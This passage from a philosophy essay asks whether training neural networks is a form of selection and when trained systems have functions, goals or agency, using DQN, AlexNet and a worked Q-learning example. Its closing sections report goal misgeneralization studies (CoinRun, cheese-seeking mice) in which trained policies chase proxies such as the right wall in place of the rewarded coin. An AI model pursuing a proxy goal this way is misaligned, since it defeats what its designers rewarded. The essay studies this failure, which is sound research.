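where θ is the set of weights or traits and *f* is the slope of performance. *M* rescales the response to that slope, *b* covers other systematic changes such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In natural selection, *M* is the observed variation and covariation among the traits. As the members of a population become more alike, *f* approaches the ordinary gradient at a single point. One can then describe a single set of weights with the same formula, but *M* has to come from somewhere else. In plain gradient descent it is just the step size, which an engineer chooses.

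Selection and gradient descent differ when no member of a population varies in some useful direction. Selection can't move the population that way until a mutation supplies the variation, while gradient descent can move that way immediately. Frank says that his law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, and at one point calls it "simply a notational partition of change". *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) similarly calls the Price equation's division of change "an accounting correspondence". Someone can therefore accept all these mathematical results and still deny that gradient descent is selection.

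### One network and no population

Natural selection changes the make-up of a population, while training usually modifies one network. Whitelam and colleagues point out that their result applies even to a single network that mutates and keeps some of its mutations. But this shows only that the equation holds without a population. Someone who thinks selection requires rivals can still deny that this network undergoes selection.

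Another reply is that the learner's actions form the population. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) treats a policy and a population as interchangeable descriptions, because sampling an action from a policy is mathematically the same as picking a random individual from a population with the same proportions. The probabilities of A and B must also add to 1, so any gain for one is a loss for the other. This resembles Garson's requirement that the members of a population affect one another's chances.

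However, the members of Garson's populations are individuals that exist at the same time, such as nerve connections. If the two-action learner chooses A first and gets a reward, its weight rises even though no B has ever occurred. The tendencies to choose A and to choose B don't compete either, because with a single weight they are the same tendency described in two ways. So on Garson's theory, the learner probably has no selected function.

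Some training methods use real populations. Frank describes one that tries many sets of weights scattered around the current set, ranks them by performance and moves towards the best. If having a function requires rivals, a network trained this way could have functions that a network trained by the sampled rule lacks, even if both ended up with the same weights. Garson could accept this, but in both cases results determined what the training kept, so it is hard to see why the presence of rivals should matter.

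Other historical theories don't need a population here. Buller's doesn't require rivals, and Shea lists learning from feedback as a separate item. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, builds on Shea's list and maps learning onto selection. The learning system takes the place of the population, and its dispositions or combinations of weights take the place of traits. Feedback determines which of these features persist, as reproduction does in evolution. Butlin grants that the analogy isn't perfect, but he needs only that features persist because of what they do in both cases.

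### Calculated changes

Mutations arise without regard to their usefulness, whereas gradient descent calculates a change that should help. But the sampled version of reinforcement learning still has undirected variation in its actions. The learner tries A or B by chance, and the reward comes afterwards.

The supervised version has no such variation, because nothing depends on the learner trying A. Its first step is more like an engineer calculating what a pump would do before anyone builds one. Wright's formula can include this kind of case, since the weight rises because a higher weight would tend to bring about agreement with the teacher. Millikan's basic definition is harder to satisfy because it requires earlier items to have actually had the effect, and the learner may never have chosen A before the first supervised step.

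One can answer that the learner's output is the probability p, not a choice of action. An image classifier, for example, gives a probability for every label. Supervised training does respond to that output. The step is 1 − p, which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.01 when p reaches 0.99. Training then barely changes the weight because its output is nearly correct. This fits Butlin's description of training as preserving weights with the right effects and modifying those with the wrong ones.

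The description fits the reinforcement learner less well. A successful choice of A changes the weight, strengthening the tendency to choose A, while an unsuccessful choice of B leaves the weight unchanged. This pattern depends on the update rule. Many methods first subtract the average reward, which is 0.5 when w = 0. Choosing A then adds 0.5 × 0.5 to the weight and choosing B adds −0.5 × (−0.5), so either choice raises it by 0.25.

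### What there is to copy

Nothing in the learner reproduces the way genes do. The weight after a supervised step passes Millikan's rough test for a copy, because it depends on the weight before the step. If *w* had been 0.3 before the step, it would have been about 0.73 after it instead of 0.5. But a marble's position also depends on where it was a moment earlier, and nobody would call the later position a copy of the earlier one. Passing the test in this way is therefore too easy to show that training involves reproduction.

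A better candidate is the learner's second choice of A, which might be a copy of its first. If it had chosen B the first time, its probability of choosing A now would be 0.5 instead of 0.62. This is a much weaker connection than the one between a photocopy and its original. Many earlier choices each contribute a little to the probability of a later choice of A, so that later choice has no single original either. Whether this is enough depends on how far Millikan's full definition covers learned behaviour, which was already in dispute.

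If selection doesn't require copying, we risk including lifeless things that merely last, like the marbles on the shaken tray. But the learner's disposition has changed, and the marbles' hasn't. The learner began by choosing A half the time, and the rewards for choosing A can raise that to 99%. Past success has produced its disposition to choose A, rather than just preserving a learner that already had it.

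### A marble in thick oil

Training also resembles the marble's own motion. In thick oil a marble moves at a speed proportional to the force on it, so its distance *x* from the bottom follows

dx/dt = −(k/c)x

where *c* is the strength of the friction. This is gradient descent on the energy ½kx². Whitelam and colleagues derived their result from existing mathematics for a particle moving in a landscape of energy, by treating the network's weights as the particle's position and the loss as the height. If rolling downhill isn't selection, why should training be?

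The objection confuses the training process with the dispositions that training leaves behind. During training, the weight behaves much like the marble. If someone resets it from 3 to −1, further training raises it again. The weight never quite comes to rest, because p never reaches 1, but the steps become tiny. One can accept that this process only seeks equilibrium, or nearly so. The historical claim is about the learner's tendency to choose A, which remains when training stops. A learner with a fixed weight of 4.6 goes on choosing A 99% of the time. If someone then resets the weight to −1, it stays there and the learner chooses A only 27% of the time. The marble's descent, by contrast, changes its position but not its disposition to roll.

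An objector could connect the marble to a disposition. Suppose the position of a marble on an oily track sets *w*, and someone has shaped the track so that its slope always matches the gradient of the learner's expected reward. As the marble rolls down, the learner becomes more likely to choose A. The weight follows the same equation as in training, and this time the motion leaves the learner with a new disposition.

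But suppose A stops earning a reward halfway through. The marble keeps rolling, because the track's shape is already fixed. Under sampled training, the weight would stop rising. The marble's learner comes to choose A because of the rewards only in the sense that someone took them into account when shaping the track. The same is true of a program that calculates every step from a fixed table of rewards. In such cases, the effects of choosing A affect the learner's history through a designer's expectations rather than, as in sampled training, through what happened when the learner chose A.

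Even sampled training doesn't give this learner a goal by the combined standard drawn from the plankton example. It receives no information about its surroundings and can't correct its course, so its tendency to choose A is neither plastic nor persistent. Butlin also denies that learners of this kind are generally agents, because their actions don't affect what they face next.

### Same equation, different history

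Suppose the weight has gone from 0 to 0.5. The cause could be a rewarded choice of A, a supervised step, a random mutation that the strict program kept, or an electrical fault that changed the number in the computer's memory. In every case p rises from 0.5 to 0.62, and the Price equation gives a covariance of 0.12. One can call 1.24 the relative fitness of A each time, but with the electrical fault this only restates how much A's share grew.

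The four histories differ in what would have happened if B had earned the reward instead. Choosing A would then have earned nothing and left the weight at 0. The strict program would have rejected the mutation. The supervised step would have been the same unless the teacher had also changed the answer, and the fault would have happened anyway. Finding out whether the learner chooses A because of the effects of that choice requires knowing how the weight would have changed if the effects had been different.

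The replicator equation is a better guide to this because it includes the rewards. But it can also fail to show a history in which effects mattered. Suppose that A and B both earn 1. The sampled rule then adds 0.5 after a first choice of A and subtracts 0.5 after a first choice of B, so the average change is zero. The replicator equation also gives zero, because r_A − r_B is zero. Yet each reward makes the chosen action more likely next time. The learner's first five choices have about a 13% chance of all being A, and if they are, p rises to about 0.83.

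Biologists call this sort of accidental change in a population "drift", and on a theory that requires selection of one alternative over another, choosing A has no function here. But each choice of A earned a reward, and without those rewards p would still be 0.5. On Wright's formula, or on a theory that counts learning from feedback separately, this learner tends to choose A because choosing A earned rewards, even though choosing B would have earned the same rewards.

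## An image classifier and an Atari player: which training histories give goals

Unlike the two-action learner, a bird that learns to eat red pellets receives information about its surroundings. When a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. The bird pecks at various things as it explores, the red pellets turn out to be good to eat, and the bird comes to peck whenever that state occurs.

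On Dretske's account, this learning turns the pecking into an action. As Butlin presents the account, a system's output of type B is an action when three conditions hold:

(i) Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment.

(ii) The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.

(iii) It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

For the bird, R is the visual state, E is the presence of a red pellet, and B is pecking. Normally, the state's connection with pellets helps explain why it now makes the bird peck, so condition (iii) is met. Dretske concluded that the state has come to represent red pellets, and that the bird pecks because it "thinks" one is there. Condition (iii) would fail if an experimenter monitored the bird's brain and rewarded pecks during that state whether or not a pellet was there.

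The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked in 1991 why evolution or design couldn't set up the same arrangement as learning. A thermostat has a state that correlates with low temperature, and its designers connected that state to the heating because of that correlation. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must contain some state that correlates with the season. One reply is that neither seems to be an agent, but Dennett could ask what justifies saying so. Butlin suggests that an agent needs some independence from the information that went into its original form. A thermostat turns on the heating because of what an engineer knew, whereas the bird pecks because of what happened when it pecked before. Butlin says that a full defence would need more, and grants Dretske the learning requirement to discuss a different problem.

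The requirement excludes a lot of behavior. Suppose a second bird hatches with a tendency to peck at red pellets because pecking at them fed its ancestors. Even if it moves exactly as the first bird does, its pecking is not an action on Dretske's account.

### Rewards and purposes

Operant conditioning is learning from the results of one's behaviour. The usual example is a rat that presses a lever for food, and it seems to fit Wright's formula. Pressing tends to produce food, and the rat presses because pressing has produced food before. But if someone disconnects the lever, the rat keeps pressing for a while, although this no longer tends to produce food. So it is debatable whether the rat ever pressed because pressing tends to produce food, or only because earlier presses did.

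The psychologist B. F. Skinner claimed that operant behaviour is "essentially the field of purpose". In *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism* (1976), Ringen found limited support for this in the philosopher Charles Taylor's analysis of everyday talk about goals. In *Operant Conditioning and Teleology* (1980), Porpora objected that operant conditioning is not a teleological explanation, that it explains the behaviour of higher animals badly, and that its central principle tacitly assumes a teleological capacity in the animal.

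Porpora had also objected that Wright's analysis is ambiguous. Ringen's reply, *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* (1985), argues that the ambiguity is an advantage, because it lets Wright's analysis handle counterexamples to Porpora's analysis. Some operant behaviour then counts as goal-directed on Wright's analysis. But Ringen conceded that common sense seems to handle the same examples by connecting goals with belief and desire, which might count against his view.

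In the 1990s, Ringen argued in *Adaptation, Teleology, and Selection by Consequences* that reinforcement and natural selection are both selection processes, and that such processes are neither mechanistic nor teleological. This is partly a disagreement about the word "teleological". A follower of Wright could accept Ringen's whole account of how reinforcement works and still call reinforcement teleological, because past effects explain present behaviour. Neither usage distinguishes a response that earns a reward at once from one that makes a later reward possible. Butlin's account of goals depends on that difference.

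### AlexNet and DQN

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too permissive. His example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that classifies images by assigning a probability to each of 1,000 categories. After supervised training, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes a high probability for "panda". Training has preserved the weights that connect this pattern to that output because the pattern correlates with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Its function is to classify images, much as a heart's function is to pump blood.

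Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games at a human level in 2015. DQN receives the pixels on the screen, chooses among the moves open to a human player, and gets the change in the game's score as its reward. Its engineers trained it on each game separately, and it lost its ability to play one game when trained on another. The change in score is a poor guide by itself, because a move that earns no points now may be the only way to reach a screen where high scores are possible.

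DQN deals with this by a method called Q-learning. It estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards counting for less. After each move, it adjusts the estimate by a fraction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

*R* is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action that looks best there. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The fraction is called the learning rate.

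A two-step game is enough to show what the method does. Suppose a learner starts in a hallway. Going right gives a reward of 0.3 and ends the game. Going left gives no reward but leads to a room, where one more step gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and every value starts at zero. The learner tries both directions equally often and updates its values in order as it moves.

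| Passes along each path | Going left | The step in the room | Going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 | 0.2625 |

On the first pass, going left earns nothing and leads to a step whose value is still zero, so the value of going left stays at zero. The step in the room then earns 1, and its value rises to 0.5. On the second pass, the error for going left is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and half of that is added to its value, bringing it to 0.225, the same as the value of going right. On the third pass, the error is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225, again 0.45, so the value of going left rises to 0.45 and exceeds the value of going right. With more passes, the value of going left approaches 0.9 and the value of going right approaches 0.3.

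Going left never earns a reward itself. Its value rises only because of where it leads, and would have stayed at zero if the room had been empty or if the discount had been 0, which makes a learner ignore everything after the immediate reward. It also matters that the learner tries both directions equally often. After one pass, going right has a value of 0.15 and going left has a value of 0, so a learner that always chose the higher value would never go left again.

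Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental, meaning that a system produces an output because the output helps it do well over a whole episode of interaction. On his view, an entity is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to promote some kind of feedback over whole episodes.

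AlexNet fails this test because its answers don't affect which image comes next. Even if they did, the loss wouldn't measure the effect. If labelling a blurred picture of a dog "cat" always brought up an easier picture next, training would still push AlexNet towards "dog", because the loss compares its answer only with the correct label for the current picture.

Other training methods also pass the test. The program R-Max builds tables of where each action leads and how much reward each state gives, then chooses by looking several steps ahead. After exploring both paths, it could calculate that going left leads to a reward of 1. Monte Carlo control plays many whole episodes and averages the total reward that followed each choice. With the same discount, it would give going left a value of 0.9 after a single pass, without storing anything about the room. Butlin counts all three kinds of learner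 as agents because the effects of their outputs on later inputs influence what they learn to do.

### Functions for features and goals for systems

Butlin generalises from these cases to any process of selection or learning that creates standards of success. He says such processes have five elements, which take different forms in natural selection, AlexNet's training and DQN's training.

| Element | Natural selection | AlexNet | DQN |
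|---|---|---|---|
| An entity with features that persist or change | A population and its traits | The network and its weights | The network and its weights |
| An environment | The population's surroundings | The training images and their labels | The game |
| Inputs | The conditions a new generation faces | An image | The pixels on the screen |
| Outputs | What the organisms do | Probabilities for the labels | Moves in the game |
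| Feedback | Numbers of offspring | The correct label | The change in score and the next screen |

All three processes can give functions to features of the entity. For example, the weights behind AlexNet's panda pattern have the function of classifying pandas correctly.

A goal requires a more specific kind of process. In DQN's training, the feedback includes the next screen as well as the score. The system stores information about how inputs relate to later feedback, and uses it to change its weights in ways that usually make greater reward more likely. We can then explain a move by its contribution to the score over a whole game. Butlin attributes the goal to the whole system because only the whole system takes part in these sequences of moves.

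The plankton example suggested a different standard, that selection must have kept a system's way of correcting its course because the corrections brought about a certain effect. DQN probably meets that standard as well. If the ball in a game bounces somewhere unusual, DQN can move its bat to meet it, and training strengthened such responses because they led to points. AlexNet has no course to correct, since each task ends after one answer. If the plankton's response to light is inherited, they meet this standard but not Butlin's, which requires learning. Butlin says that his account covers only one meaning of "goal" and that biological cases would be a good test of it. The account would gain support if most animals turned out to be agents and most other organisms didn't.

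Natural selection makes this test difficult. The number of offspring an animal leaves depends on its whole life, so selection can favour behaviour that helps only much later, such as storing food for the winter. Monte Carlo control similarly lets later results determine which choices persist, without representing the steps in between. If it can give a learner goals, perhaps selection can give a squirrel goals even when its hoarding is innate. Butlin could answer that Monte Carlo control records what followed each choice, while selection produces one result for a whole animal and does not record which act was responsible. The two processes do differ in how much information they use, but it is less clear why having a goal should depend on that difference.

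### Imitators

Suppose engineers record what DQN does on every possible screen, then use these records as the correct answers for training a second network by supervised learning. After training, the second network always makes the same move as DQN. It is as plastic and persistent as DQN, but Butlin denies that it is an agent.

His reason is that the second network's training did not depend on what the moves led to. DQN's moves are in the records because they led to points, so instrumental value helps explain where the training data came from, but it played no part in how the second network learned from that data. In the hallway, if the room had been empty, the original learner's value for going left would have stayed at zero, but an imitator would still have learned to go left as long as the records showed that move.

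No test of behaviour could support this distinction. The test in *Agents and Devices* (2018), for example, compares two explanations of a system's observed inputs and outputs. In the agent explanation, the system has a goal and a policy that mostly pursues it, while in the device explanation it follows a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An observer finds the best-fitting version of each, calculates how probable it makes the behaviour, and combines the results with background knowledge to estimate the probability that the system is an agent. DQN and its imitator would get the same estimate.

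Copied weights are a harder problem for Butlin. It would be odd to say that DQN loses its goals when someone copies its weights to a new computer. But copying a file, like supervised training, takes no account of what the moves lead to. If the copy has goals because its dispositions derive from DQN's training, then the imitator should have goals too, since its dispositions also derive from that training. The imitator's moves even pass Millikan's rough test for copies, because it would have moved differently on a given screen if DQN had.

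Butlin might say that the copy keeps the weights that rewards shaped, while the imitator acquires its own. That would make goals depend on how a network stores a disposition, although the rewards depended only on its moves. His verdict is more secure if engineers instead calculate the best policy and train a network to follow it, because that network doesn't inherit its dispositions from any earlier learner.

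### Frozen policies

Engineers often stop training a reinforcement learner once it plays well enough and then use it with fixed weights. If an agent is a system that can learn from the effects of its outputs, the network is an agent before training begins and stops being one when its weights are fixed. Butlin finds this view somewhat attractive but prefers to start from actions. An output is an action if the right kind of learning produced it. On his account, a learner that begins by moving at random gradually becomes an agent as learning explains more of what it does, and it remains one after its weights are fixed.

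Suppose the room in the hallway example stops giving reward after the third pass. If the learner continues to train and to try both directions equally often, its value for going left rises to about 0.62, because the step in the room still has its old value. It then falls to 0.51, 0.35 and 0.225. By this time the value of going right is about 0.30, which makes it the higher-valued choice. A learner frozen after the third pass would go left for as long as it ran.

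Butlin's account allows us to call this a mistake, because the frozen learner goes left as a result of training that reinforced going left for the reward it brought. He bases agency on a system's history partly because that history can set standards that the system's present behaviour fails to meet, as the history of hearts does for a damaged heart.

Other definitions have trouble with frozen systems. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) draws on the idea that an agent would change its policy if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently. A frozen learner would not change its policy, so it seems not to be an agent. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, similarly criticise treating learning as a search for the solution to a task, when it could be seen as adaptation. If adaptation is what matters, a frozen policy is only the product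 of adaptation that has stopped.

The case of a person who can no longer learn supports Butlin. Someone with severe amnesia may be unable to form new habits but can still go to the kitchen to make tea, and it would be strange to deny that this is an action. The comparison with a frozen policy isn't perfect, because the person can also notice that the kettle is empty and think of another way to get hot water. The policy might do something similar, but only if training had already given it responses to such situations.

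### Planners and bandits

A planner is a program that uses a model of its environment to find the best policy. Suppose an engineer gives it a table showing that going left from the hallway leads to a room where a step earns a reward of 1, while going right earns 0.3 immediately. The planner calculates that going left is worth 0.9 and goes left on its first attempt. Butlin argues that being able to plan with a model it has been given is not enough to make a system an agent, because it has learned nothing and has little autonomy.

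This verdict depends heavily on the learning requirement that he granted to Dretske. The planner goes left because of what going left leads to, and it calculates this more explicitly than the Q-learner does. R-Max would choose the same way from the same table. The only relevant difference is that R-Max filled in its table by exploring, while an engineer filled in the planner's.

The difference matters when the table is wrong. If the room is empty, the planner still goes left because of the engineer's false belief. R-Max would have found the room empty while exploring. But if R-Max had stopped learning before the room was emptied, it would go left too. It would then differ from the planner in where its information came from, not in what it can do now. Butlin seems to have kept this distinction in later work. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides, his article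 *The agency in language agents* excludes systems whose success comes entirely from their designers' knowledge. It also excludes single lucky changes that don't come from a systematic capacity to learn.

Butlin excludes bandit learners for a different reason. They have to find out which of several actions gives the most reward, and like the two-action learner they do learn, but their actions don't affect what they face next.

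This makes the bird hard to classify. Suppose an experimenter drops in pellets at random, and each red one is tasty as soon as the bird eats it. Pecking at one pellet doesn't affect which pellets come later, so the bird's task is much like a bandit problem with varying inputs. Butlin could say that the bird is still an agent because its learning method *can* take later effects into account, even though this task doesn't require it. But a Q-learner's method can do so too, even when its engineers give it only bandit problems. So either that Q-learner is an agent despite its simple task, or the bird's pecking isn't an action until it starts to affect what the bird meets next.

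### Reasoning at the time of action

Accounts of agency based on a system's current workings avoid these questions about its past. Butlin's main objection is that they do not easily distinguish AlexNet from DQN, since neither reasons much before responding. He accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first.

Turner (2023), in *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, would probably not be troubled by the objection. He compares calling every trained policy an agent to a detective calling a suspect "criminal" before investigating. He thinks the name fits once someone has found that the policy works in a certain way, for example by searching several moves ahead for a path to an internally represented goal. He points out that reinforcement learning researchers were calling their policies agents by 1995, well before deep learning, so they had not studied which training methods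 produce this kind of processing in large networks. Turner leans towards thinking that reinforcement learning helps produce it, but regards this as an empirical question.

A commenter on Turner's post gave a reason to expect reinforcement learning to produce goals more often than supervised training does. Supervised training checks every output closely, while reinforcement learning often gives a reward only after many steps. To earn such delayed rewards, a network has to learn instrumental behaviour, and it may also develop some internal representation of a goal. On this argument, a history of reinforcement learning is evidence that a system has goals, but not part of what it is to have them.

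After three passes, the hallway learner goes left because 0.45, its number for going left, is larger than 0.2625. It doesn't predict that it will enter a room. The number for going left is larger because of past rewards in the room, which someone who looked only at the two numbers could not know. A critic can accept this explanation and still object that it concerns how the learner acquired its disposition, not whether it has a goal now.

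In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin puts more weight on a system's present reasoning. He holds that reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search forward with a model of their environment can also act for reasons. R-Max would be an example, since it can go left on the grounds that the room contains a reward. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2024) counts this as a more advanced way of pursuing goals, but not as acting for reasons. He thinks that acting for reasons requires beliefs, and may also require the ability to reflect on one's reasons and approve or reject them.

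Dung accepts that a learned sensitivity to instrumental value contributes to agency, but he treats it as the minimum for planning, which is one of his five dimensions of agency, along with goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and intentionality. Following Dennett, he holds that a system has a goal in the minimal sense if attributing the goal helps people predict, understand or control what it does. This doesn't require any history, so a chess program can have the goal of capturing its opponent's queen even if it has never learned anything. A pocket calculator has no goals, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state.

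This gives a simple answer about imitators and frozen policies, which have the same goals as any learner that behaves the same way. But it brings back the equilibrium problem. A child who knew no physics could predict that the marble will keep returning to the bottom of the bowl by supposing that it wants to be there. Dung could reply that the goal adds nothing to a prediction based on gravity and the shape of the bowl, but in principle one could also predict every move of the chess program from its code. He holds that goals consist in objective patterns of behaviour, not just in someone's interpretation, but the marble's return is an objective pattern too.

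Some recent accounts demand more of a system's present abilities. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model what would happen if one acted in various ways as essential to agency. R-Max has this ability, and so does the planner that Butlin excludes. The Q-learner in the hallway has only its stored values, so it seems not to qualify. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) accepts that any autonomous system can pursue goals it was given, but reserves agency for systems that develop new goals as they operate. By that standard, a network that only learns to raise a game's score would be goal-directed without being an agent.

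Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that an explanation of agency that appeals to real internal representations should require some unity of purpose among them. The hallway learner has little that could conflict, because it has two stored values for its choice and one source of reward. In a large network, a single reward doesn't guarantee this unity, because training may strengthen several dispositions that work together in the training environment but conflict elsewhere.

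Butlin explains a reinforcement learner's actions by their contribution to greater reward. Abel and colleagues call it a dogma of their field that all goals can be understood as maximising a reward signal. In the hallway, a learner that goes left and takes the next step always reaches both the room and the reward. If someone freezes its weights and then moves the reward elsewhere, it will still go to the room.

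## CoinRun: which effect a trained policy was selected for

Real networks have behaved much like the imaginary hallway learner that keeps going to the room after someone has moved the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to play CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game.

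The 100,000 training levels had different layouts, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues tested the policy on levels with the coin in a random place. The character still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one the reward specifies. Dying or getting stuck would have been a failure of capability instead.

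A character that runs right will touch many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and measured how often this happens. On 50,000 test levels, the trained policy got the coin 59.13% of the time, and an untrained program that only moved or jumped to the right got it 55.50% of the time. They think the difference may just reflect the trained policy's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. On one level, the character left the coin behind in plain view and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

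The coin may still have slightly influenced the policy. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that could not detect the coin would miss it, and their policy missed it less often.

Another experiment let the character pass through the wall at the end, to test whether the policy was heading for the wall or just going right. The character reached the wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time. A second part of the trained network, called the critic, estimates future reward and helps to train the part that chooses moves. Its estimates were highest beside the wall, and across 950 images, a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. So the same training left the two parts with different substitutes for the coin, moving right for the part that chooses moves and the wall for the critic.

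### Moving the coin during training

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place on just 2% of the training levels, the policy went for the coin much more reliably, and a higher percentage helped further. The change in the rewards was small. Suppose that a policy that always goes right gets the coin on 59% of those unusual levels, while one that looks for the coin always gets it. Over the whole of training, the second policy gets the coin more often by only

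0.02 × (1 − 0.59) = 0.0082

which is less than one level in a hundred.

Experiments after CoinRun show that so few exceptions are not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was somewhere else in about 10% of the training levels. In a similar game where the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough.

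They also proved a result that helps explain this. Suppose each level gives a total reward between 0 and 1, and a policy that heads for the corner does as well as possible on all but a proportion α of the levels. Its average reward is then at most α below the best possible average. If training stops once a policy is that close to the best, it may stop with one that heads for the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried training methods that concentrate on the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If the mouse ignores the cheese, those tend to be levels with the cheese away from the corner. These methods usually needed fewer such levels than standard training did. The most flexible method, when given the exact best reward for each level, worked even when only one level in 100,000 had the cheese away from the corner. But when it had to estimate the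 best reward in a more complex game with keys and chests, it did worse than standard training.

Other remedies are harder to assess. Armstrong and colleagues raised the success rate in CoinRun to 71.70% with their company's proprietary algorithm. The algorithm used images from the new levels to produce two candidate rewards, and a person then picked the right one. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a planning system will misgeneralize less if it learns to reject unsuitable targets. *Institutional AI* (2026) still calls CoinRun the classic experiment.

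### Selection of and selection for

On the original training levels, the character got the coin if and only if it reached the right end. Did training select the policy for getting the coin or for reaching the right end?

Sober's distinction between selection *of* hearts that thump and selection *for* pumping is the usual tool for separating effects that go together. He illustrated it with a child's toy. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes a version in which a cylinder has three levels separated by two layers with holes in them, with bigger holes in the upper layer. The small balls are red, the medium ones blue and the large ones yellow. After the cylinder is shaken, all the balls at the bottom are small and red. There has been selection of red balls and of small balls, but only selection for small ones, because their size let them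 through the holes.

According to Sober's *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully in that population. Sober was replying to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, whom he takes to argue that if two traits always occur together, there can't be selection for one and not the other. They thought natural selection couldn't tell the two traits apart because it has no mind. Sober answers that it doesn't need to, because one trait can keep animals alive while the other doesn't. For example, the heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, and biologists could find out which effect keeps animals alive by muffling the thump in some animals and stopping the pumping in others.

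CoinRun makes this kind of test easy because, on the test levels, the game still gives a reward for touching the coin, wherever it is, and gives nothing for reaching the right end without it. So touching the coin caused the reward during training. Standing near the end wall accompanied the reward but didn't cause it, since touching the coin would have earned the same reward without a wall beside it.

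But going right took the character to the coin, whereas a ball's colour doesn't help it through a hole. A character kept at the left would have earned nothing. By Sober's definition, training therefore selected for going right as well as for getting the coin.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, even the cause of the reward is unclear. They trained a policy to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line was in the way. During training, the rewarded object was both yellow and a line. If the game identified that object by an internal code, neither its colour nor its shape caused the reward, although either could have helped the policy find it.

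### What a frog's detector is for

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about frogs for decades. Leopard frogs flick out their tongues at small dark things that move past at a certain distance and speed. Their eyes can't distinguish a fly from a pellet that moves the same way, but the response fed their ancestors because enough of the small dark things around them were flies. Philosophers, who usually ignore the frogs' other prey, disagree about whether the frog's detector is for flies, for food or for small dark things. In 1990 Fodor argued that theories based on selection can't settle this, because detecting any of these would explain equally well why the detector spread.

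Many defenders of selection answer by asking what would have happened if the candidates had not occurred together. If the dark things had been pellets, the detector would not have evolved. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles. The philosopher Kim Sterelny concludes that the detector is for flies. Millikan uses similar reasoning to conclude that it is for food, since frogs would not have evolved to catch flies that didn't feed them.

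Researchers can rerun training, which they can't do with the evolution of frogs. When Langosco and colleagues separated the coin from the right end on some of the levels, training produced a policy that went for the coin. This seems to support the view that the original policy was selected for getting the coin. The mouse experiments show a weakness in this argument. If the cheese had been away from the corner on 10% of the levels, the mouse would have learned to find it, but if this had happened on only one level in a thousand, standard training would still have produced a mouse that went to the corner. The second case is closer to a history in which the cheese never moved. So if we go by the closest alternative history, the argument implies that the mouse was selected for reaching the corner, not the cheese.

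Goode and Griffiths (1995), in *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction*, have a different objection. If flies had not helped frogs survive and reproduce, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that did. By the same reasoning, the frog's detector is for "fitness-enhancing things", and so is every other detector that natural selection has produced. In CoinRun, the corresponding answer is that the policy is for getting reward, whatever the reward is given for. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) comes close to this answer by basing the function of a set of weights on its role in minimising the training loss. If that means the weights' function is to lower the loss, every trained network has the same function. If it means their function is whatever they did that lowered the loss, Fodor's problem applies again.

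Artiga thinks that both the counterfactual argument and Goode and Griffiths's objection misuse Sober's distinction. Sober's definition concerns what caused success in the actual population, not what would have evolved in another one. This definition also supports a reply to Goode and Griffiths. Food can cause an animal to reproduce more, but the food's being fitness-enhancing isn't a second cause. Similarly, the coin caused the reward, and calling the coin rewarding doesn't add another cause.

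This still leaves open whether a perceptual state represents the means or the end. Neander holds that it represents the features of the environment that it has the function of responding to, so a frog's or toad's state would represent something small, dark and moving. Millikan and the philosopher David Papineau look instead at whatever uses the state. *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives the example of a monkey's alarm call, which means that the situation is one in which the response of the monkeys that hear it would be appropriate. The frog's digestive system needs food, so on this approach the frog makes a mistake if it swallows a pellet.

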